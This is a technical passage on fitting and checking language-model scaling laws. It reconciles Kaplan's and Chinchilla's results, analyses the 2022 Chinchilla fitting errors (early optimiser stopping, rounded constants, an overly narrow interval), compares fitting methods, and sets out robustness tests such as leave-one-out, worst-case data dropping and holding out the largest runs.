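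Five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters each including embeddings, gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out. Changing the training recipe had less effect. The exponent was 0.58 with one learning rate for all models, and between 0.46 and 0.49 with the best rate for each model, depending on how the rate fell during training. These models are tiny and read only 16 tokens of context, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the counting error than for its size.

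### Correcting the recipe step by step

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result with 16 models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then removed its suspected causes one at a time. Their training budgets ranged from 1.25×10^16 to 2.56×10^19 FLOP, and they ran the experiments on two datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They estimated the exponents with a variant of Approach 2.

| Set-up, with each row adding a correction | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's budget, RefinedWeb |
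|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Tuned optimiser settings | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out. Pearce and Song describe nearly the same omission, because the last layer has as many parameters as the embedding table, and in Kaplan's models the two shared one set of weights. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving out the last layer reduces the counted size of the largest model by 8 percent and of the smallest by 94 percent.

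The second correction shortens the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size, which is longer than the ideal training run at small budgets. To get past the warm-up, models at those budgets had to train on more tokens than was ideal, which left less compute for parameters. As a result, the best model sizes at small budgets came out too small, and the fitted line was too steep. Porian and colleagues instead set the warm-up to one token per parameter.

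The last correction adjusts the batch size, the learning rate and how heavily the optimiser smooths its estimate of how noisy the updates are. Kaplan's batches of 524,288 tokens gave the small models only a few hundred updates at their best token counts. Porian and colleagues tuned these settings on small models and used power laws to choose them for larger ones.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that their result differed from Kaplan's because Kaplan's team had not matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Matching it, between the second and third corrections, lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571 on RefinedWeb. The final set-up uses a constant learning rate and reaches 0.497, so the Chinchilla result does not require matched decay. Matched decay does lower the loss, so a laboratory still has good reason to use it in a real run.

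The final column gives the recommended model size at Chinchilla's compute budget, which is more than four orders of magnitude above the largest that Porian and colleagues tested. Together, the corrections reduce it from 3 trillion parameters to 77 billion, close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion.

### How much is range and how much is recipe

On RefinedWeb, the exponent falls by 0.338 in total. Counting the last layer accounts for 0.129 of that, or 38 percent, and the warm-up and optimiser settings account for the rest in almost equal parts. On OpenWebText2, counting the last layer accounts for 48 percent of the fall. The counting error matters only because the models are small, so it is fair to attribute roughly two fifths to a half of the gap to the range of model sizes and the rest to the training recipe.

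Pearce and Song attribute a far larger share of the gap to the counting error than Porian and colleagues do, partly because the two groups start from different exponents. Pearce and Song explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, from which Kaplan's team had already removed the effect of oversized batches, while Porian and colleagues start from the unadjusted one. When Porian and colleagues put the counting error and the long warm-up back into their tuned set-up, they obtained 0.717, about 0.22 above the fully corrected value. Optimiser tuning therefore explains little of the gap that Pearce and Song set out to explain.

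The two accounts still disagree about how much the warm-up matters. Pearce and Song explain nearly the whole gap without it, but in the sequence above it contributes almost as much as the counting error. Model size may be part of the reason. Most of the parameters in Pearce and Song's trained models were in the embedding table, so the counting error had a larger effect than it would across models of up to 901 million parameters. Refitting the tuned runs of Porian and colleagues with only the counting error restored would show how much of the 0.22 it explains. Li and colleagues came close to this when they refitted those runs without the embedding parameters in N, and found that the fitted laws changed substantially, with differences that grew with scale.

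The effects of range and recipe are also harder to separate than the percentages suggest. Porian and colleagues point out that larger models would reduce all three faults, because the last layer becomes a negligible share of the network, a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the run, and the loss depends less on the optimiser settings. Kaplan's recipe caused most of its error in the smallest models. A team with a poor recipe could have improved its exponent by dropping its smallest models, but it would then have had to extrapolate from a shorter range.

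With a good training recipe, small runs distort the fit much less. Porian and colleagues refitted their tuned results using only the eight smallest budgets and obtained an exponent of 0.483. Dropping the two smallest of those budgets changed it to 0.489. When they instead used estimates of the losses under perfect tuning at every model size and training length, the same exclusion moved the exponent from 0.457 to 0.5. They also refitted their full set of budgets with different upper cutoffs, and the estimate became steadily more accurate and more certain as the cutoff rose.

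The range also affects forecasts of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the best loss at each compute budget C with a power law that had no floor, C^(−0.057). Pearce and Song found a similar exponent, between 0.066 and 0.069, when they fitted the same formula to losses simulated from the Chinchilla law, again over Kaplan's range and without embeddings. The formula fits well over that range even though the simulated losses have a floor, but extrapolated far enough, it would predict a loss near zero.

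Including a floor does not remove the problem, because its fitted value depends on which budgets the analyst uses. Porian and colleagues fitted their best losses as a floor plus a power of C. Their first fit gave a floor of 2.01. Adding one more budget lowered it to 1.78, and adding a second lowered it to 1.68. They then trained a model with 901 million parameters at 8×10^19 FLOP, about three times their largest budget, and measured a loss of 2.943. All three curves predict about 3.0 at that budget, but at Chinchilla's budget they predict 2.40, 2.29 and 2.25.

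## Fitting the curve and checking that the fit has converged

After choosing the runs, an analyst has to find the constants that fit them best, and a faulty search can change the forecast as much as dropping runs does. The allocation exponent from the 2022 Chinchilla constants is 0.056 lower than the one from the converged refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, while the five outlying runs shift the exponent by 0.054.

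### Approach 3 as computed

Approach 3 looks for the values of E, A, B, α and β that minimise

Σ Huber(log L̂(N, D) − log L)

where the sum runs over all training runs, L̂ is the predicted loss and L is the measured one. Hoffmann and colleagues searched over log A, log B and log E instead of A, B and E. This keeps all three constants positive, and it brings them closer in size to the exponents. In the 240-run fit, A is 482 and B is 2,085, but their natural logarithms are only 6.2 and 7.6. The predicted log loss becomes

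log L̂ = log(e^(log E) + e^(log A − α log N) + e^(log B − β log D))

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the three exponents are 0.597, −1.029 and −1.034, so the terms are 1.817, 0.357 and 0.356. They add up to a predicted loss of 2.53, whose logarithm is 0.928. If the measured loss were 2.55, the residual, which is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus that of the measured loss, would be −0.008.

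The team minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton optimiser. Newton's method uses a function's slope and curvature to step towards its minimum. A quasi-Newton method saves computation by estimating the curvature from how the slope changed over recent steps. L-BFGS stops when the slope or the latest improvement falls below a set tolerance.

The function can have several local minima, so the result may depend on where the search starts. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore started a search from every point of a grid, with five values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B, and kept the best of the 4,500 results. They also checked that the best starting point was not at the edge of the grid.

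### The loss function as a partial exclusion

For a residual z, the Huber loss is z²/2 when |z| ≤ δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) when |z| > δ. The magnitude of its slope, which measures how strongly a run influences the fit, therefore stops growing once |z| reaches δ.

The worst of the five outlying runs has a residual of about 0.28 from the 240-run fit. Under squared error, a run with that residual influences the fit as much as 28 runs that each miss by 1 percent, but the Huber loss with δ = 0.001 reduces its influence to that of one such run.

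The Huber loss therefore partly excludes runs beyond the threshold. It has the same effect as a least-squares fit that gives each of these runs a weight of δ/|z|, which is never zero. The outlier gets a weight of 1/280, and a run that misses by 1 percent gets 1/10. Unlike a cut-off on high losses, the Huber loss treats runs above and below the curve alike, so it does not favour runs that got a low loss by chance.

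With a threshold of 0.1 percent, the rule applies to most of the data, not just outliers. Reading errors in the recovered losses are about 0.01 on losses of 2 or more, which is several times the threshold. The fit is then close to one that minimises the average absolute error, so it follows the median run instead of the mean. This may be why Hoffmann and colleagues found that lowering the threshold below 0.001 did not change their predictions.

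They also used the Huber loss to explain why Approach 3 recommended smaller models than the other two approaches. Runs at or below 10^21 FLOP had larger residuals, so the fit treated them as outliers and followed the runs that used more compute, where the best model size grew more slowly. The explanation was plausible, but Besiroglu and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.51 with the same loss function and threshold. Their data lack some of the original runs, but the main cause of the difference was probably the optimiser.

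The choice of loss function affects some forecasts more than others. Czech and colleagues fitted the same 217 Chinchilla runs in several ways. The last two columns below are calculated from their fitted constants at a budget of 10^26 FLOP.

| What the fit minimises | E | α | β | a | Best model size | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the loss | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.567 | 2.3 trillion | 1.95 |
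| Squared error in the log loss | 1.893 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 2.0 trillion | 1.94 |
| Huber loss | 1.827 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.557 | 2.1 trillion | 1.89 |

The recommended model size varies by only about 15 percent, but the predicted loss varies by 0.06. The five outlying runs change that loss forecast by slightly less, 0.05.

### The optimiser that stopped early

Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Both versions have the same best fit, because dividing a function by a constant does not move its minimum. But averaging makes every slope smaller, and the optimiser stops when the slope falls below a fixed tolerance, so it can stop farther from the minimum.

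Suppose we fit 400 runs and the optimiser stops when every slope is below 10^−5. If the data penalty is 10 percent of a run's loss, that run can contribute at most 0.001 × 0.1 = 10^−4 to the slope with respect to log B. If the objective sums the runs' contributions, the runs above and below the curve have to balance almost exactly before the optimiser stops. If it averages them, each run contributes at most 2.5×10^−7, and the optimiser can stop with 40 more runs on one side of the curve than the other.

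After Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla study, confirmed that the averaging had ended the search early in both the main fit and the bootstrap.

To measure how much worse the 2022 constants fit than the converged ones, Besiroglu and colleagues turned the Huber loss into a probability distribution and calculated how likely the 240 runs were under each set. The log-likelihood was 838 with the unrounded 2022 constants and 880 with the converged ones. If the 2022 constants had been correct, refitting all five would have raised it by about 2.5 on average, rather than the observed 42. The two curves look alike on a plot of the data, but at Gopher's compute budget the optimal ratio is about 59 tokens per parameter with the 2022 constants and 18 with the converged ones.

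Multiplying the whole objective by 1,000 and running the search again would have exposed the fault. The scaling doesn't move the minimum, so if the constants change, the first search had not converged. Restarting from the reported constants with a tighter tolerance tests the same thing.

### An interval 0.001 wide

The early stop also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law to 100 random samples, each containing 80 percent of the data, and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the allocation exponent:

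| Approach | Estimate of a | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed model sizes | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 0.014 |
| 2, fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 0.072 |
| 3, direct fit | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 0.001 |

The interval for Approach 3 is 72 times narrower than that for Approach 2, although both came from the same programme of experiments. The Approach 3 interval also excludes the value of about 0.4565 calculated from the unrounded constants.

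Besiroglu and colleagues calculated how many runs such precision would take:

1. Their standard error for a is 0.018. An 80 percent interval extends 1.28 standard errors in each direction, so its width is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 ≈ 0.046, which they rounded to 0.05.
2. The published interval is 0.001 wide, so theirs is about 50 times wider.
3. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Making it 50 times narrower takes 50² = 2,500 times as many runs.
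4. With 240 runs to begin with, that comes to 240 × 2,500 = 600,000.

Their paper gives the last step as 240 × 2,116, or about 508,000 runs, where 2,116 is the square of 46, the ratio before rounding. The published endpoints are also rounded, so the true width could have been almost 0.002, in which case about 127,000 runs would have been enough. That is still about 300 times as many as Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

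The interval was so narrow because every refit stopped close to where it started. All the samples therefore gave nearly the same constants, and the spread between them measured the optimiser's tolerance instead of the uncertainty in the data. Sun and Xiao reproduced the effect with their 115 runs. Independent refits gave an interval about 0.045 wide, but starting every refit from the same converged fit gave a narrow one.

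Sun and Xiao call this kind of restart a common shortcut. It is harmless if the optimiser then runs to convergence, because it will find each sample's own minimum. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the grid of starting points in their bootstrap, but they used BFGS, a related optimiser that stores the full curvature estimate, and found that it got very close to the minimum anyway. Readers who see a very narrow interval should therefore check how far the constants moved from their starting values.

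### Rounding the exponent

The rounding of the published exponents was a separate fault, unrelated to the optimiser. Comments in the paper's source file give β as 0.2849, not 0.28, and lowering β by 0.0049 multiplies the data penalty by D^0.0049. For a run of 10^11 tokens, the factor is

(10^11)^0.0049 = e^(0.0049 × 25.3) ≈ 1.13

The rounded law therefore overstates the data penalty by about 13 percent. For a model with 5 billion parameters trained on that many tokens, rounding all the constants raises the predicted loss from 2.204 to 2.236. This 1.5 percent error is large compared with the Huber threshold of 0.1 percent.

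Rounding the constants hurt the fit more than stopping the optimizer early. The log-likelihood of the 240 runs is 562 with the rounded constants, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 after convergence, so rounding accounts for 87 percent of the gap. An analyst who wants a round exponent can avoid most of this loss by rounding β first and then refitting the other constants, since a smaller B would offset much of the change in β. Without refitting, the relative error in the penalty is roughly the rounding error in β times ln D, so β needs at least three decimal places to keep the penalty's error near 1 percent at 10^11 tokens.

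Other researchers had already built on the 2022 constants. In their summary for Epoch AI, Besiroglu and colleagues list a study by Sardana and colleagues of the trade-off between training and serving costs, one by Faiz and colleagues of carbon footprints, and the design of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model. The blog post *chinchilla's wild implications* also used the constants to argue that developers might run out of text. Even unrounded, the 2022 constants overestimate how much text is needed, by about 80 percent at Gopher's compute budget.

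### Starting points, loss functions and optimisers

Li and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on the same three datasets that they had filtered by model size and ratio. They compared five ways of choosing the starting point:

- all 4,500 points of the original grid
- the 1,000 grid points with the lowest fitting loss before any optimisation
- the single grid point with the lowest fitting loss
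- 100 points drawn at random
- the constants published in 2022

On the recovered Chinchilla runs, starting from the 2022 constants gave almost the same constants back, although the full grid reached a lower fitting loss. The optimiser had again stayed close to its starting point. Starting from a published law is therefore risky, because the fit will seem to confirm that law.

On the runs of Porian and colleagues, every method except starting from only the single best grid point gave much the same law. On Li and colleagues' own runs, starting from the single best point came closest to the 2022 law, and using the full grid came out furthest from it. They took this as a sign that the function is hard to minimise and has many local minima. It is not a reason to use fewer starting points, because the full grid includes the single best point and so cannot do worse on the fitting loss.

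In one study, changing the loss function altered the results less than most of the other fitting choices did. The loss functions tested were the Huber loss on log losses, the Huber loss on raw losses, squared error and absolute error. The recommended amounts of data still varied widely, and no loss function gave consistently higher or lower recommendations than the others across the three datasets.

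They also compared L-BFGS in several settings with BFGS, non-linear least squares and a grid search. Many of the results agreed, and those that differed showed no clear pattern. BFGS gave the same answer regardless of its tolerance and whether it used exact or estimated gradients. The L-BFGS answer sometimes changed with these settings, which is consistent with the 2022 fault.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) compares similar choices of optimiser and loss function on held-out runs with up to 1,024 times as much compute. L-BFGS with the Huber loss had an average error of 0.8 on the fitted runs and 9.0 on larger fixed-compute runs, in units of 10^−5 of Huber loss. Another optimiser with squared error had average errors of 0.9 and 10.6. If most residuals exceed the Huber threshold, the errors in the loss are about 0.9 and 1.0 percent on the fitted runs,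 and 9 and 11 percent on the held-out runs. The comparison somewhat favours L-BFGS with the Huber loss, because that method minimises the same quantity used to score it. The choice of method mattered far less than the distance of the extrapolation, and the error on the fitted runs was a poor guide to the error on larger runs.

### How far a grid search falls short

Fitting from a grid of starting points returns the best fit found, but doesn't show how much better the true minimum is. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a search that does show this. They replaced each exponent α with e^(−α) and measured N and D relative to the smallest values in the data, so that raising any constant in the rewritten law raises every predicted loss.

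For any box of possible constants, the predictions at the lowest and highest corners then enclose all the predictions inside the box. If a measured loss lies outside that range, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the range. Adding up these minimum errors gives a lower bound on the fitting loss of every fit in the box. The algorithm discards boxes whose bound is worse than the best fit found so far and splits the rest, until no remaining box could improve on that fit by more than a chosen amount. The guarantee covers only the range of constants the analyst specified.

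On four published datasets, including the recovered Chinchilla runs and the Llama 3 runs, the usual procedure with 3,125 starting points ended between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum fitting loss. On the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points did better than 3,125, because the two grids do not share their points and the optimiser reached different local minima.

Some of this shortfall may come from the same fault as in 2022. Mlodozeniec and Frei give an objective that averages over the runs, and they ran L-BFGS with its default settings. Repeating the test with a summed objective would show how much of the shortfall comes from the tolerance and how much from local minima.

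Finding the minimum does not determine the forecast either. For each dataset, other constants fitted at least as well as the grid search's result. At 20 tokens per parameter and 300 times the largest training budget, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. In a synthetic example with a three-constant law, the estimates from two fits within 1 percent of the minimum differed by a factor of 75.

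Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for very different models fitting the same data almost equally well. Much of it is ordinary sampling uncertainty. With 100 runs and squared error, a fit whose error is 1 percent above the minimum is only about one standard error from the best fit, so the data cannot rule it out. A bootstrap with converged refits should show much of the same spread, which reporting only one fit hides.

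### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Approach 2 avoids this search, since a parabola has an exact least-squares solution, but it can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. Let x be the natural logarithm of N/N*, the distance from the best model size at a fixed budget. The loss law then becomes

L = E + P·(e^(−αx) + (α/β)·e^(βx))

where P is the model-size penalty at the optimum. Near x = 0, the second derivative is αP(α + β) and the third is αP(β² − α²). If α and β differ, the third derivative is not zero and the curve is steeper on one side of the minimum than on the other. A parabola is symmetric, so the best-fitting one shifts sideways to make up for this.

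The size of the shift follows from fitting a parabola to the cubic term. With 15 model sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between N*/k and kN*, the estimated minimum moves by approximately

0.114 · (α − β) · (ln k)²

P does not appear in this expression, so the shift is the same at every budget. The allocation exponent is therefore correct, but every recommended model size is off by the same factor.

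Czech and colleagues confirmed the pattern in noise-free simulations. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the recommended number of tokens was 0.3 percent too low when the grid extended from half to twice the best size, and 5.1 percent too low when it extended from one-sixteenth to 16 times. When α was three times β, the errors on the same two grids were 1.7 and 23 percent. The formula gives nearly the same errors. With the exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 from Besiroglu and colleagues, the error stays below 2 percent even on the widest grid, so if their fit is right, this bias matters little for the Chinchilla data.

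An off-centre grid causes a different error, which appears even when α and β are equal. Researchers do not know the best model size before the experiment, so they centre each grid on a guess. The parabola approximates the curve around that guess, and its minimum lies between the true minimum and the centre of the grid. With both exponents at 0.31 and a narrow grid centred on three times the best token count, the estimate is about 4 percent too high. Wider grids reduce this error but increase the one from unequal exponents.

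The allocation exponent is again correct if every grid is off by the same factor, but if that factor changes with the budget, the exponent is wrong and the error increases the further the fit is extrapolated. Czech and colleagues simulated grids that were centered on the optimum at 10^17 FLOP and drifted to three times the best token count at 10^21. When they combined this drift with unequal exponents and extrapolated to 10^24 FLOP, the error in the token count reached almost 35 percent.

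The published fixed-compute curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's language model show signs of off-centre and drifting grids. Czech and colleagues designed their filter for dropping points to correct these problems, which probably waste more compute for models that combine text with images or audio, because their exponents tend to differ more. Using published laws for two such models, the team simulated a narrow, drifting grid and found that Approach 2 would waste 8 and 10 percent of a budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, compared with 0.2 percent for Llama 3's law.

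### Searching only α and β

Czech and colleagues recommend a direct fit of the loss law with a simpler search. Once α and β have values, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are known numbers for every run, and the law is a straight-line formula in E, A and B. Ordinary least squares then gives the best E, A and B exactly, with no search. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for α and β.
2. At each grid point, solve for E, A and B by least squares and record the squared error.
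3. Start an optimiser from the best grid point and let it adjust only α and β, solving for the other three constants again at every step.

This method is called VPNLS (variable projection with non-negative least squares). A grid of 1,024 points has 32 values for each constant when it covers two constants, but only 4 for each when it covers five.

Searching over only α and β also removes the flat directions in which an optimiser tends to stop early. In one noise-free example with all five constants, the curvature of the squared error was 3.5×10^11 times as large in the steepest direction as in the flattest, and the flattest directions lay almost entirely along A and B. With only α and β, the ratio was about 11. Part of the larger ratio comes from units, because A is in the hundreds while the exponents are below 1. Searching over log A instead of A removes that part even with all five constants.

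To compare the methods on noisy data, Czech and colleagues simulated runs from a known law with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, whose true allocation exponent is 0.25. They used two to four compute budgets, 4 to 32 runs per budget, three noise levels and drifting grids, and ran 9,216 fits with each method. The table gives each method's largest error in the exponent.

| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
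| Approach 2 | 716% |
| Approach 3, one random starting point, no logarithms | 296% |
| Approach 3, grid of starting points, no logarithms | 74% |
| Approach 3 with logarithms and a grid of starting points | 44% |
| Search over α and β only | 34% |

An error of 716 percent puts the exponent about 1.8 away from its true value of 0.25, which is too far off to be useful. Errors of 44 and 34 percent put it off by 0.11 and 0.085. These are the worst results from thousands of fits, some to as few as eight runs, with noise of 0.05 to 0.2 in the loss. Another experiment used noise of 0.01 to 0.05 to match real data. The two best methods were typically about equally accurate, so the main gain came from using logarithms and a grid of starting points.

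Approach 2 was also less efficient than the direct fits, even when it was unbiased. With equal exponents, centred grids and realistic noise, its estimates had about eight times the variance, so it would need roughly eight times as many runs for the same precision.

The Chinchilla law generated the data in these simulations, which favours the methods that fit the law directly. Approach 2 relies only on a smooth minimum at each budget and a power law through the minima, so it could do better than a direct fit if the real loss surface had another shape. The simulated noise was also normally distributed and equally large at every budget, the case that squared error handles best.

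The two-parameter search relies on an exact solution for E, A and B that depends on squared error. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that this shortcut does not carry over directly to the Huber loss on log losses, which in their experience extrapolates better. The search makes optimisation more reliable but loses the partial exclusion of outliers that the Huber loss provides, so keeping or dropping runs like the five Chinchilla outliers has a larger effect on the curve. Czech and colleagues removed outliers before fitting in most of their work with real data.

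## Measuring how far the result depends on particular runs

A converged fit gives the best constants for one set of runs. To find out how much a forecast depends on individual runs, an analyst has to change the set and refit. The change can range from removing one run to setting aside every model above a certain size, and different changes expose different weaknesses.

### Leaving out one run at a time

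The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the law to all the runs and record the result of interest, such as the allocation exponent a or the forecast loss at a target budget.
2. Remove one run, refit, record the new result and put the run back. Do this for every run.
3. Sort the runs by how much their removal changed the result.

Leaving out each of the 245 runs in turn takes 245 refits, which is quick if each refit starts from the constants fitted to the full data. Each refit still has to converge, or the results will all stay near the starting point, as they did in the 2022 bootstrap.

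A straight line on logarithmic axes needs no refitting, because the effect has an exact formula. Removing point j changes the slope by

−(u_j − ū)·r_j / (S·(1 − h_jj))

Here u_j is the point's position on the log scale, ū is the mean position, S is the sum of squared distances from the mean, r_j is the point's height above the line, and h_jj is its leverage, which measures how strongly the point affects its own predicted value. A point has much effect only if it is both off the line and far from the mean. A point at the end of the range also pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its residual, so an influential run can look ordinary in a residual plot.

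Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used six models to fit a curve that converts a model's loss into its average error rate on 17 benchmark tasks. The curve predicted the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within 0.05 percent. When they refit the curve without the largest of the six, which had 1.4 billion parameters, the prediction was off by 10.64 percent.

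The procedure works poorly when several runs are wrong in the same way. Removing one of the five Chinchilla outliers leaves four that pull the curve in nearly the same direction. A common variant, which predicts the loss of each removed run and averages the errors, mainly tests interpolation because most runs have neighbours on both sides. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, found that adding a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family made the forecast for larger models worse, and that cross-validation on the smaller models did not reveal the problem.

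### Leaving out a model size or a budget

Runs with the same model size share a network shape and often a learning rate, so one bad choice can affect all of them. To detect this, the analyst refits the scaling law once for each size, leaving out all runs of that size. The same procedure works for budgets and for ratios of tokens to parameters. For example, Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend.

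Suppose a team uses Approach 2 with seven budgets and obtains an exponent of 0.512. The table uses made-up data to show the exponent after removing each budget in turn.

| Budget removed (FLOP) | Best size compared with the fitted line | Exponent without this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2×10^18 | 2% above | 0.516 |
| 10^19 | 2% above | 0.514 |
| 3.2×10^19 | 5% below | 0.510 |
| 10^20 | on the line | 0.512 |
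| 3.2×10^20 | 2% above | 0.511 |
| 10^21 | 11% below | 0.522 |
| 3.2×10^21 | 10% above | 0.496 |

When the fit includes all seven budgets, a is above one half, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls slowly as compute grows, but it rises if the largest budget is excluded. The 10^21 FLOP budget is further from the fitted line than the largest budget, but removing it has less effect because it is closer to the middle of the compute range.

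The jackknife also gives a standard error from the spread of the seven results. With G groups, the standard error is the square root of the product of (G − 1)/G and the sum of the squared differences between the G results and their mean. Here it is 0.018, so the data were never convincing evidence that a was above one half.

Removing a group of runs at the end of the range also shortens the range, so a large change in the extrapolation may mean that the group was faulty, or only that the remaining runs don't constrain the slope well. Training a few more runs at that end would distinguish the two. A fault in the recipe used for every model, such as the long warm-up in Kaplan's set-up, remains whichever group the analyst removes.

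### The smallest set of runs that changes the conclusion

Influential runs need not share a size or a budget. Finding the worst possible set means trying every combination, and 245 runs contain about 7 billion sets of five. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed an approximation for this problem in economics. It gives every data point a weight w, which is 1 if the point is in the data and 0 if it is not. Let φ be the result of interest. A first-order Taylor expansion around the full dataset gives

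φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + Σ (w_n − 1)·ψ_n

where φ(1) is the result with every weight equal to 1, and ψ_n is the derivative of φ with respect to the weight of point n. Under the approximation, dropping point n changes φ by −ψ_n, and the effects of several points add up. The search is then short:

1. Fit the data once and calculate ψ_n for every point.
2. Sort the points. To push φ down, start with the largest positive ψ_n.
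3. Remove points in that order until the sum of their effects is enough to reverse the conclusion.
4. Refit without those points to check that the conclusion really changes.

Because the last step is an exact refit, a positive finding is certain. In data from a Mexican trial of microcredit, which offers small loans to poor households, Broderick and colleagues found that removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the average effect on household profit. Some other results they examined held even after 5 or 10 percent of the data was removed.

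Standard errors do not capture how much a result depends on particular runs. A standard error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the change from dropping the most influential 1 percent of the data does not shrink to zero, because 1 percent of a larger dataset contains more points. This sensitivity is high when the estimated effect is small compared with the noise, even if the model is correct and there are no gross outliers.

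The closest use of the method to scaling laws seems to be on language-model rankings. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, changed which model ranked first. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, were more robust. The researchers confirmed every change by refitting, but note that their search can miss other sets whose removal would change the ranking.

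Such misses are likely with the small datasets common in scaling studies. In the made-up example, ψ for the largest budget is 0.0086, so the approximation predicts an exponent of 0.503 without that budget, but refitting gives 0.496. The approximation leaves out the factor 1 − h_jj, which is only 0.54 for the smallest or largest of seven budgets. Removing every budget with a positive ψ lowers the predicted exponent only to 0.501, so the search finds no set that brings it below one half, although removing the largest budget alone does. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene-activity data, notes that the approximation is best when the removed set is a small part of the data. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) notes that an approximation may perform quite differently on the worst-case set than on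 an average one.

A second difficulty is that Broderick and colleagues assume the equations defining the fit are smooth, but the usual fit of the Chinchilla law uses the Huber loss, whose slope has a sharp corner at its threshold. Most runs have residuals beyond the threshold, so the calculated derivatives depend heavily on the few runs within it.

Scaling-law fits take so little compute that an analyst can refit the law directly instead of using the approximation, even for all 29,890 pairs of 245 runs. For larger sets, the analyst can drop the run whose removal changes the result most, then repeat with the remaining runs, which takes 1,215 refits for a set of five. This search can still miss runs that change the result only when removed together. On the Chinchilla data, it would test whether removing fewer than five runs could move the exponent as far as removing the known outliers does.

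### Refitting under every defensible combination of choices

The tests so far keep the analysis fixed and vary the runs. An analyst can also vary the exclusion rules, the way of counting parameters, the loss function and the law:

1. List every choice that a competent analyst might make differently, with its reasonable options.
2. Form all combinations and delete those that make no sense.
3. Fit each combination to convergence and record the forecast.
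4. Report the whole range, and show which choice accounts for most of it.

The recovered Chinchilla runs could be fitted with or without the five outliers, with or without runs above 10^21 FLOP, and with three parameter counts and three loss functions, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 fits. Published reanalyses cover only some of these combinations, and their exponents range from about 0.51 to 0.57. Fitting all 36 would show how the choices interact. For instance, dropping the outliers may matter much more under squared error than under the Huber loss.

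The share of fits that agree with a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. All 36 fits use the same runs, and an analyst can make a result look robust by listing many choices that barely affect it. The results also depend on which options the analyst considers defensible, so it helps to list them before fitting.

A single fit for each combination still doesn't show the near-ties that Mlodozeniec and Frei found within one dataset. For a law with three constants, they could compute guaranteed limits on the forecast range in under a minute each. For five constants, the calculation took too much computation at the precision they needed, so they used a local search instead. The true ranges for those laws are therefore at least as wide as the ones they reported.

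### Holding out the largest runs

None of these tests compares the forecast with a measured result. Holding out the largest runs does:

1. Choose a cut-off, for example 10^19 FLOP, and set aside every run above it.
2. Fix the exclusion rule, the law and the loss function using only the smaller runs.
3. Fit, predict the held-out losses and compare them with the measured ones.
4. Refit to all the runs for the final forecast.

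Gadre and colleagues carried out an influential early test. They trained 104 models on three text collections and assumed that α = β, which reduces the Chinchilla law to four constants:

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

M is the number of tokens per parameter, a and b are fitted coefficients, and η is half the common value of α and β. The fit used only five runs, with at most 411 million parameters and 2.4×10^19 FLOP of compute in total. The law predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 percent, although that model took 300 times as much compute to train as the five runs combined. The error was also 0.7 percent for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens.

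The test of the larger model was not entirely blind. The team first trained 435 small models and kept those with the best loss for their compute. Models between 5.2×10^16 and 5.2×10^17 FLOP had losses below the trend, probably because they had trained for more steps than their neighbours, so the team excluded them. When it then chose four model shapes that followed the remaining trend, it saw that the trend also matched models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The 900-billion-token run, at 640 tokens per parameter, is the stronger test.

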